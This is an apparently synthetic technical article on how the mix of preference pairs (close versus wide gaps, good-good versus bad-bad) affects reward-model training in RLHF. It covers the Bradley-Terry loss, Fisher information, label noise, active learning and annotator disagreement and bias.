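# Comparing good with good and bad with bad: how the mix of preference pairs shapes a reward model

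## Preference pairs, reward models and the three kinds of comparison

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the response's quality. Developers use these scores to train the policy, a separate language model that will answer users. Since nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or truthful answer, the reward model has to learn from examples, usually preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. The label looks the same whether both responses are excellent, both are useless, or one is sound and the other wrong.

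People often claim that preference pairs of equal quality, good against good or bad against bad, are wasted effort or even harmful. Whether that is right depends on what a reward model learns from comparisons and how it learns it.

### From sampled responses to a trained policy

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: produce a language model that can follow requests, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training the text predictor GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the method.

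The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then sampled several responses to each prompt, mostly from this fine-tuned model. A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs on one prompt give different answers, some better than others. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative of it. As a result, the developer does not fully control the mix of pairs. A strong model will give mostly good answers to an easy prompt, and a weak model will give mostly bad answers to a hard one.

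Next, about 40 contractors hired by OpenAI ranked the sampled responses from best to worst, four to nine at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. In each pair, the better response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels can mislead because, as Lambert points out, the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown, and sometimes every response to a prompt is wrong.

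To build the reward model, the team removed the fine-tuned language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. The pairs from a single ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in the same training step stopped the overfitting.

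OpenAI's team then trained the policy on the reward model's scores. The policy wrote a response to a new prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. Humans labelled nothing at this stage, so the reward model had to score every response the policy wrote, including ones unlike any the annotators had compared. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the real quality stalls or falls. The team therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from its starting point. The penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

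### What the loss can see

Turning "this one is better" into a training signal takes an assumption about how preferences relate to scores. Nearly all reward models use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, the chance that response 1 beats response 2 becomes

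$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a reward model scores two responses at 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the first response three times in four. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

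$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the annotator picked the first response, the loss is 0.29. If they picked the second, the loss is 1.39, and training would pull the two scores together or reverse their order.

The assumption requires the log-odds of preferences to add up. For example, if A beats B with log-odds of 1.1 and B beats C with log-odds of 0.4, then A must beat C with log-odds of 1.5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition: the log-odds around every closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. If annotators' preferences run in a circle, no set of scores can reproduce them. When the condition holds, the scores are unique except for an additive constant.

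Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss. In the example, adding 10 gives scores of 12.0 and 10.9, but the difference is still 1.1, the predicted chance is still 75%, and the loss is still 0.29. Subtracting 5 gives −3.0 and −4.1, with the same difference, chance and loss. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the general case: any amount added to the score of every response to a prompt, even a different amount for each prompt, cancels out of the preference probabilities. The loss therefore depends on the gap between two responses' scores and not on their level, so a pair of brilliant essays and a pair of failed ones can produce exactly the same training signal.

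Developers have to fix the zero point some other way. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' own answers scored zero on average. When the labellers evaluated the finished models, they also rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7. These ratings measure absolute quality directly, but the reward model's loss can't use them.

An arbitrary zero point is mostly harmless for the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows in a lemma that two reward functions lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged. A badly placed zero can still make training noisier, which is one reason to normalise rewards. The lemma doesn't apply when only some of the responses shift. If the rewards for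 all the good answers to a prompt fell by 10 and those for the bad answers stayed the same, the policy would learn to write bad answers.

### Level and gap as separate axes

A preference pair can be described by its quality level, which is how good the responses are in absolute terms, and its quality gap, which is the difference in quality between them. In an invented example, an expert uses a scale of 0 to 10, with 5 as the pass mark, to grade four responses to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil at the top of Mount Everest?"

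| | Response | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 71 °C, because the air pressure there is about a third of that at sea level. | 9 |
| B | About 71 °C. | 6 |
| C | 100 °C. | 3 |
| D | Well above 100 °C, because thin air makes water boil later. | 1 |

Ranking these four gives six pairs.

| Pair | Type | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | good–good | 3 |
| C over D | bad–bad | 2 |
| B over C | good–bad | 3 |
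| B over D | good–bad | 5 |
| A over C | good–bad | 6 |
| A over D | good–bad | 8 |

A and B are both correct, but almost anyone who wanted to understand the answer would find it easy to choose between them. The gap between them is the same as the gap between B, which is correct, and C, which is wrong. C and D are both wrong, but C only ignores the altitude, while D has the physics backwards. A good–good pair can therefore have a clear gap, and a good–bad pair can be close if one response barely passes and the other barely fails.

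The type of a pair also depends on the choice of pass mark. If the pass mark rises to 7, B becomes a bad answer and A over B becomes a good–bad pair, although neither response has changed and the gap is still 3. Good–bad pairs have larger gaps on average because their scores can span the whole scale, which is probably why people so often confuse a pair's type with the size of its gap. Below, a "close" pair has a small gap and a "wide" pair has a large one, whatever the level of the scores.

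### Direct preference optimisation and its evidence

Some of the experiments on preference pairs use no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It takes the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. When this reward is put into the Bradley–Terry loss, the prompt term cancels, just as the 10 added to both scores did. Minimising the resulting loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against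 the starting model.

DPO results are only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models, even though the two methods share their data and form of loss. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both ordinary reward models and DPO-style models, whose rewards are implicit, from the same six language models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The implicit reward depended more on the exact wording of a response. Raising it for one answer could leave unchanged, or even lower, the reward of another answer with the same meaning. Ordinary reward models did better when the team paraphrased or translated the test responses, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the test switched to mathematics and code.

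*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a similar weakness. On test data resembling the training data, there was almost no difference, with the ordinary reward model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was more accurate more than 90% of the time, and the implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst. If close pairs hurt a DPO policy, the cause might therefore be a sensitivity to wording that is weaker in a separate reward model.

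DPO experiments usually measure how often the finished policy beats a rival. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes a rare attempt to vary only the quality level of the pairs. It compares training on 2,000 pairs of high-quality responses with training on 2,000 pairs of low-quality ones, all from UltraFeedback and all with identical scores for the chosen and rejected response. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B was 2.68% after the good pairs and 2.88% after the bad ones. For Mistral-7B, it was 4.20% after the good pairs and 3.27% after the bad ones. The paper concludes that level has a slight positive effect, much weaker than that of the score gap, but even a slight effect seems poorly supported when the two models' results go in opposite directions. And since the two responses in each pair had the same score,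 it is hard to say what the models learned from the labels. The win rates also don't show how accurately a reward model would score good and bad responses after such training.

### Four claims in one

The case against same-quality pairs has a respectable published relative. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* proposes filtering preference data by the difference in reward between the two responses, and reports better reward models and better policies as a result. But that filter works on the gap. The popular version of the claim is about level, and it bundles together at least four complaints:

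1. Each label carries little information. If two responses are nearly equal, the annotator's choice is close to a coin toss, and seeing how the coin landed supposedly teaches the reward model very little.
2. The labels are less reliable. Annotators who can barely tell two responses apart will disagree more and make more mistakes.
3. The distance between levels goes unlearned. Suppose the only comparisons for the Everest prompt were A over B and C over D. Scores of 2.0 and 0.9 for the correct answers and 12.0 and 10.9 for the wrong ones would fit both labels as well as any sensible scoring with the same gaps, and a policy trained on those scores would prefer the wrong answers.
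4. Part of the quality range is never seen. A reward model that has only compared good responses has to guess at the scores of bad ones, and the other way round.

The objections about low information and unreliable labels apply to close pairs, whether or not they straddle the pass mark, and hardly apply to A over B. The unlearned distance and the unseen range are problems with the dataset as a whole, and adding the right pairs can fix them without removing the good–good or bad–bad ones.

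The remedies can also conflict. Zhao warns that labels are noisy and expensive when the two responses in a pair are too similar, which favors wide gaps between them. But Zhao also warns in the same passage that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach a model when to refuse or how to format an answer, but not subtle truthfulness.

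## How much one comparison teaches at different quality gaps

Critics of same-quality pairs say that a label on two nearly equal responses carries little information. One can test this claim by calculating the gradient of the loss, which is the correction a reward model receives from one labelled pair, or the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines the model's parameters. The two calculations give different results because a close pair can produce a large correction and still carry little information.

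### The correction from one pair

Let $d$ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(d)$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\,(1-\sigma(d))\;\nabla\,(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected response's. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$, called the "push" here, is the model's probability that the rejected response would be preferred.

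If the model scores the two responses equally, the push is 0.5, whichever one the annotator picked. The push falls to 0.25 if the chosen response is ahead by 1.1, and to 0.007 if it is ahead by 5. It rises to 0.75 if the chosen response is behind by 1.1, and to 0.993 if it is behind by 5. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. It also concentrates on annotators' mistakes, since a wrong label on a pair that the model correctly scores far apart produces nearly the largest possible push.

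If many annotators label a pair that is really a tie, half of the 0.5 pushes go one way and half the other, so they cancel. If the better response wins 55% of the time, the pushes balance when the model also predicts 55%, because 55 pushes of 0.45 equal 45 pushes of 0.55. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss brings the model's predictions as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the real preference probabilities. Close pairs therefore make training noisier but don't bias it, provided the labels reflect annotators' real preferences.

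In practice, the opposing updates cancel less neatly, because reward-model datasets typically compare a given response only once, as Sun, Shen and Ton point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). The updates then have to cancel across different but similar pairs, and a large network may memorise the random label of each pair instead.

The other factor in the gradient, $\nabla(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, depends on how differently the network represents the two responses. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the entries of an internal representation $h$. The gradient for those weights is proportional to the push times $h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$. If the two representations are nearly the same, the weights barely change, even when the model has ranked the pair wrongly.

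*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. Among pairs with almost the same push, the gradient still grew with the distance between the two answers' representations. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients. A typical reasoning pair compares a correct program with a copy that has one logical error. This is a good–bad pair with a wide quality gap, but the two texts look almost identical. Two good answers written in very different ways would produce a larger gradient.

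The proposed remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses' representations, relative to a running average of that distance. Across two base models and two training sets, it raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points, but slightly lowered accuracy in some other categories. Standard training evidently gave too little weight to pairs whose responses have similar representations.

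Removing similar-looking pairs seems to help less. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained some reward models on pairs of clearly different texts and others on random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more.

### Information in a one-parameter model

The size of a correction is a poor measure of how informative a label is, because the next label may reverse it. Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label lets us estimate a parameter, accounts for this randomness.

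Take the simplest possible reward model, with score $r = \theta x$. Here $x$ is something that anyone can count, such as the number of relevant facts in a response, and $\theta$ is an unknown weight whose true value happens to be 1. If two responses differ by $g$ in $x$, their true scores also differ by $g$, and the better one wins with probability $p = \sigma(\theta g)$. Raising $\theta$ slightly changes $p$ at a rate of $g\,p(1-p)$. The label itself is random, with variance $p(1-p)$. The information in one label is the square of that rate divided by the variance:

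$$I = \frac{[\,g\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{p(1-p)} = g^2\,p(1-p).$$

With $n$ labels, the variance of the best estimate of $\theta$ is roughly $1/(nI)$. The last column below uses this formula to give the number of labels needed to estimate $\theta$ with a standard error of 10%. Gaps are in score units, not the expert's grades from the Everest example.

| Gap $g$ | Chance $p$ that the better response wins | Information $g^2p(1-p)$ | Labels for a 10% error |
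|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.010 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |

A comparison is most informative at a quality gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. As the gap grows, the label becomes more sensitive to $\theta$ but also more predictable. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair with a wide gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is little evidence of how good either player is.

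The complaint about close pairs is therefore right for very close ones, since it takes 44 labels at a gap of 0.2 to provide as much information as one label at 2.4. But very wide pairs also provide little information, and a pair at 5 provides less than a pair at 1. A pair doesn't have to be clear-cut to be useful. At a gap of 1, annotators pick the worse response more than a quarter of the time, yet the label still provides 45% of the maximum information.

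The formula, like the loss, depends on the quality gap but not on the quality level, so a good–good pair and a bad–bad pair with the same gap provide the same amount of information.

### Adding random mistakes

Now suppose that 10% of all labels come out the wrong way round, whatever the pair, because annotators sometimes click the wrong button. The recorded label favours the better response with probability $q = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. The label's sensitivity to $\theta$ falls to 0.8 of what it was, and its variance becomes $q(1-q)$, so the information is

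$$I_{\text{flip}} = \frac{0.64\,g^2\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

The pair with a gap of 0.2 keeps about 64% of its information, the pair at 1 keeps 58%, the pair at 2.4 keeps 35%, and the pair at 5 keeps less than 5%. The peak moves down to a gap of about 1.8.

Wide pairs lose the most information to the flips because their information comes from how rarely the worse response wins. At a gap of 5, the worse response should win in 0.7% of labels. With the flips it wins in 10.5%, and nearly all of those wins are misclicks. The labels on close pairs were already almost random, so a few more errors change little. After the flips, a pair at a gap of 5 gives hardly more information than a pair at 0.2, and a pair at 2.4 gives 24 times as much as a pair at 0.2, down from 44 times.

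Close pairs would therefore be especially harmful only if some errors were not random but depended on the pair, as with a consistent preference for the longer of two similar answers.

The formula assumes that whoever fits the model knows the flip rate and corrects for it. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss doesn't correct for it. If it fitted each gap separately, it would estimate a true gap of 5 as about 2.1 and a true gap of 0.2 as 0.16. The scores keep the same order, but the gaps between them shrink, and the widest gaps shrink most.

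Experiments with real reward models show a similar pattern. Shen, Sharma and Qin randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and used them to train models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. With 30% flipped, most models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy, but Llama2-7B trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, kept only 79%. A drop of that size would take a model with a best accuracy of 70% down to about 55%, where guessing would give 50%.

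### Where one parameter is too few

The table ranks pairs by how well they determine a single weight, which is why it uses the squared gap. The ranking changes when the unknown is something else. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the classical model, in which every item has its own free score, from reward models, in which one function computes all the scores from the text. With free scores, the unknown in a comparison is the difference between the two scores, and the information about it is $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the scores are equal, and falls to 0.007 at a gap of 5. A close pair is therefore the best kind for measuring the distance between its two responses, even though it gives almost no information about the overall scale of the scores.

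Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for neural reward models. Their bound on the error in a score difference has $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, so it is about 37 times looser at a gap of 5 than at a gap of 0.2. They infer that annotators should compare responses relatively close in reward. But annotators also mislabel close pairs more often. In the paper's worked example with normally distributed scores, they label 67% of pairs correctly when responses vary little in quality and 84% when they vary a lot.

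Pukdee and colleagues, by contrast, seem to favour larger gaps. They say the number of comparisons a developer needs depends on the margin between responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another. They argue that a reward function with large margins is easier to learn, but that claim is about which reward functions are easy, not which pair to label next. In the one-parameter table, a comparison also teaches more as the gap grows, up to about 2.4.

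A real reward model has many weights, and the gap is then no longer a sufficient description of a pair. In the version that Shen, Sun and Ton use, the squared gap becomes a matrix built from the difference between the two responses' features:

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^{\top}\,p(1-p).$$

Each pair gives information only about the features on which its two responses differ, so two responses that match on every feature give none. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity, with unknown weights whose true values are both 1. One response is 3 units more accurate and the other is 3 units clearer, so their scores tie and each wins half the time. If the weight on accuracy were 1.2 instead, the more accurate response would win 65% of the time. The information about the difference between the two weights is $3^2 \times 0.25 = 2.25$, five times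 the peak in the one-parameter case. A tie can therefore be highly informative if the two responses are good, or bad, in different ways.

Developers don't know $p$ before training, so they can't choose the best pairs in advance. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains that, for free scores, the best set of comparisons depends on the scores those comparisons are meant to estimate. Developers have to estimate $p$ from a partly trained model and update the estimate as labels come in.

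### Letting the model choose its pairs

In active learning, the current model is used to pick which examples people label next. The simplest rule, entropy sampling, takes the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50. The opposite rule takes the pairs with the largest predicted gap. D-optimal design is meant to balance closeness and variety. It chooses the batch whose information matrix has the largest determinant, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights.

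Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight such rules on responses from three language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The two D-optimal rules were best at ranking 500 responses to a test prompt and at picking the best one, and their results varied less between runs. Frequent retraining on small batches improved their results further. The weight $p(1-p)$ seems to matter, because the D-optimal rules also beat a version that used only feature differences. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the theoretical reason, which is that a design without that weight is not guaranteed to be optimal. However, Shen, Sun and Ton used an existing reward model in place of human annotators, so their experiment does not show how well the rules work when people make errors on hard pairs.

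Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong goal because it reduces uncertainty everywhere, including on pairs whose winner is already clear. If the goal is to order every pair correctly, the labels should go to pairs whose winner is still uncertain, and these tend to be near-ties. The number of labels needed to settle a pair on its own grows roughly as one over the squared gap, so by the usual 95% standard a gap of 1 takes about 20 labels and a gap of 0.2 nearly 400. Because close pairs take so many labels, there is reason not to use labels elsewhere. In an idealised problem with $d$ independent directions, only one of which has a small gap $\epsilon$, Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels, compared with on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ for a rule that spreads its labels evenly.

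The rule chooses the pair with the largest difference between the uncertainty about the quality gap and the estimated size of that gap. On Anthropic's data, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design started well but then stalled, while entropy sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The rule also led when the reward models had to pick the best of eight responses, but its advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

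In a synthetic test, close pairs were worth labelling only as part of a varied set. The test's 40 hard pairs all differed along the same direction. Entropy sampling concentrated its labels on those pairs, which gave little information about the other directions, and it did far worse than every other method.

In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the information in a comparison only if it affects what the policy will do and the developer can separate it from the bias of the language model that supplies the labels. In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models, their method cut regret by 29.1% compared with an otherwise matched design that ignored the overlap between preference and bias. Regret measures how far a policy falls short because its reward is imperfect.

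The gains have been harder to find when the policy learns directly from the pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied active selection to DPO, with fresh responses from the policy at each step. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in the general abilities of one small model, Gemma-2B. The study covered models of up to 7 billion parameters and only one selection method, which first chose the prompts with the most varied responses and then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. Pairs with very wide gaps carry little information, so the result is stronger evidence against this method than against choosing pairs for their information.

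## How annotators choose between two similar responses

When annotators make random mistakes, a reward model learns smaller score gaps but still scores the better response higher. Close pairs do more harm if annotators who can't find a meaningful difference choose by an irrelevant one, such as length. Whether this happens depends on why annotators disagree, which can't be determined from agreement rates alone.

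### How often annotators agree

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of the roughly 320 pairs that both groups labelled, which they call poor agreement. They had vetted the crowdworkers on their writing, not their labels, and hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The dataset left out comparisons with the weakest preference strength, so agreement on the closest pairs was probably even lower. Shen, Sharma and Qin cite 73% for OpenAI's InstructGPT, but that is how often annotators agreed with one another, not with the company's researchers.

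Even careful annotators often disagree when two responses are close in quality, so neither rate proves that anyone was careless. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability $p$, two annotators agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is 50.5% at a quality gap of 0.2, 61% at a gap of 1 and 85% at a gap of 2.4. Agreement would match Anthropic's 63% if every pair had a gap of 1.1, and OpenAI's 73% if every pair had a gap of 1.65. Real datasets mix close and wide pairs, so a low overall rate may only mean that many pairs were close.

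Expertise doesn't seem to raise agreement much. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, so this figure measures agreement about the quality levels, not about identical texts. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed only 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, a more subjective question. Answers were more consistent when the gap between the arguments was large.

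Some published datasets look far more consistent, partly because their makers filtered out disagreements. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 when they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Dropping another 22%, whose average preference was close to zero, raised it to 0.878. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a kappa above 0.8 for every part of the dataset and credits similar filtering, along with stricter recruitment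 and quality control.

Weak preferences are the hardest to reproduce, even for the person who expressed them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", but in 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The samples are too small to establish the difference, and not every changed answer was a reversal, because people could also answer "about the same". Still, the team used only the "much better" labels to test its reward model.

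Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a similar pattern in HelpSteer3, but with far higher agreement. One annotator's choice matched the others' in 96% of votes when the preference was weak, and in 100% when it was moderate or strong. However, they counted only pairs on which the other annotators all chose the same response, which leaves out most of the hard cases.

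AI annotators also struggle to choose between similar responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four language models each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries twice, with the order swapped the second time. When the models had to name a winner, GPT-OSS-120b, the most consistent of them, reversed its verdict on 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%, where random choice would give 50%. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found the same weakness in much older models, most of which favoured whichever answer came first.

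An AI judge's stated confidence can help identify its unreliable verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares an AI judge's verdicts with people's on which of two stories is more similar to a third. The judge agreed with people at about the chance rate when its stated confidence was 2 or 3 out of 5, and 92.8% of the time when it was 5. Confidence may track accuracy less well when the judge has to decide which response is better rather than which story is more similar.

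### Carelessness, taste and real ties

Annotators can disagree because someone was careless, because they want different things, or because the two responses are equal in everything that matters. Asking the same person again, and then asking other people, helps distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Same person, asked again | Other people | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often corrects the mistake | Mostly pick the better response | Clearer instructions, attention checks, more labels |
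| Taste | Gives the same answer | Split, and stay split | Keeping every label, or learning whose taste it is |
| Real tie | May change sides | Split evenly, or all follow an irrelevant cue | Recording a tie |

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement caused by carelessness or unclear guidelines as noise that a developer should fix, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal that a developer should keep. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds that a model can learn systematic variation between annotators but not random variation. Majority voting is useful for removing careless labels, but it also discards information about users when the minority has different needs.

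A developer who can't collect more labels can instead estimate which ones are mistakes. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that annotators first form a genuine preference, and that a distraction or something else then reverses the label. They estimate the chance of a reversal for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable a language model finds the text, and how far apart the model in training already scores the two responses. A pair with an estimated chance of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the method treats the rejected response as the better one. They tested the method on DPO, not on a separate reward model. It is suited to correcting careless labels, but it could mistake a minority's taste for an error.

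Taste seems to explain much of the disagreement between annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as a disagreement if annotators chose different responses, unless everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. Disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The team read samples of them and noted the causes, often several for one pair. Differences over how much detail to give played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting played a part in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. More than 75% of the disagreements involved taste or prompts that allowed several readings.

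Annotators can disagree about which response is better even when each sees a large difference between the two. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. For example, one annotator may want a quick answer and another a full explanation. Averaging their labels makes the pair look like a tie.

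Ordinary reward models don't represent such splits well. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels. On pairs where annotators agreed, it gave the preferred response an average 79% chance of being chosen. It was about as decisive on divided pairs, and it still gave one response a 66% chance on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% for agreed pairs and 58% for ties, but the model still didn't distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. Reward models that predict a range of rewards for each response did better, since two responses can have the same average reward while one of them divides people more.

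Real ties are harder to count because many annotation tasks don't allow them. Wang and colleagues left out an "equally good" option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. This partly worked. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale. Responses that tie on a coarse scale can therefore still differ, and forcing a choice can reveal the difference. But if there is no difference to find, annotators have to choose on some other basis.

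### When a bias outweighs the quality gap

Suppose annotators lean towards longer answers, and this bias has the same effect as adding 0.5 to the longer answer's score in every pair. When the better answer is the shorter one, the bias reduces the effective quality gap from $g$ to $g-0.5$, so annotators choose the better answer with probability $\sigma(g-0.5)$ instead of $\sigma(g)$.

| True gap $g$ | Better answer wins without the bias | Better answer wins with the bias | Majority of 11 biased labels is right |
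|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 43% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 80% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 87% | 99.9% |

When the quality gap between two answers is 2.4, annotators' bias toward the longer answer lowers the better answer's chance of being chosen by five percentage points, which hardly affects a majority vote. When the gap is 0.2, the bias makes annotators choose the worse answer more often than the better one, and collecting more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. A single label is right 43% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 31% of the time, and a majority of 201 is right less than 2% of the time, because with more votes the majority is more likely to match annotators' preference for the longer answer.

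Random flips can't reverse a majority like this unless they affect more than half the labels. Xu and colleagues' correction for flips wouldn't correct the bias, because its length measures are the same whichever response is longer. It can allow for more errors on long texts, but not for errors that favour the longer response.

Adding annotators helps only if they don't share the same bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how well AI judges predict people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, pooled the votes of eight AI judges. Their majority vote was less accurate than one small model trained on human preferences, and the paper concludes that more AI judges do not necessarily provide more independent measurements.

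Dropping the close pairs would remove the cases where most annotators prefer the worse answer, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. At a gap of 2.4, the better answer wins 87% of the time, which a reward model would fit as a gap of 1.9. This is again 0.5 too small, so a model that can detect length could learn the same length bonus from wide pairs alone. It would need more pairs to do so, because a label at a gap of 0.2 carries about twice as much information about the bonus as one at 2.4.

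The outcome is different if annotators use length only to break ties. The length bonus would then come from close pairs, and removing those pairs would eliminate it.

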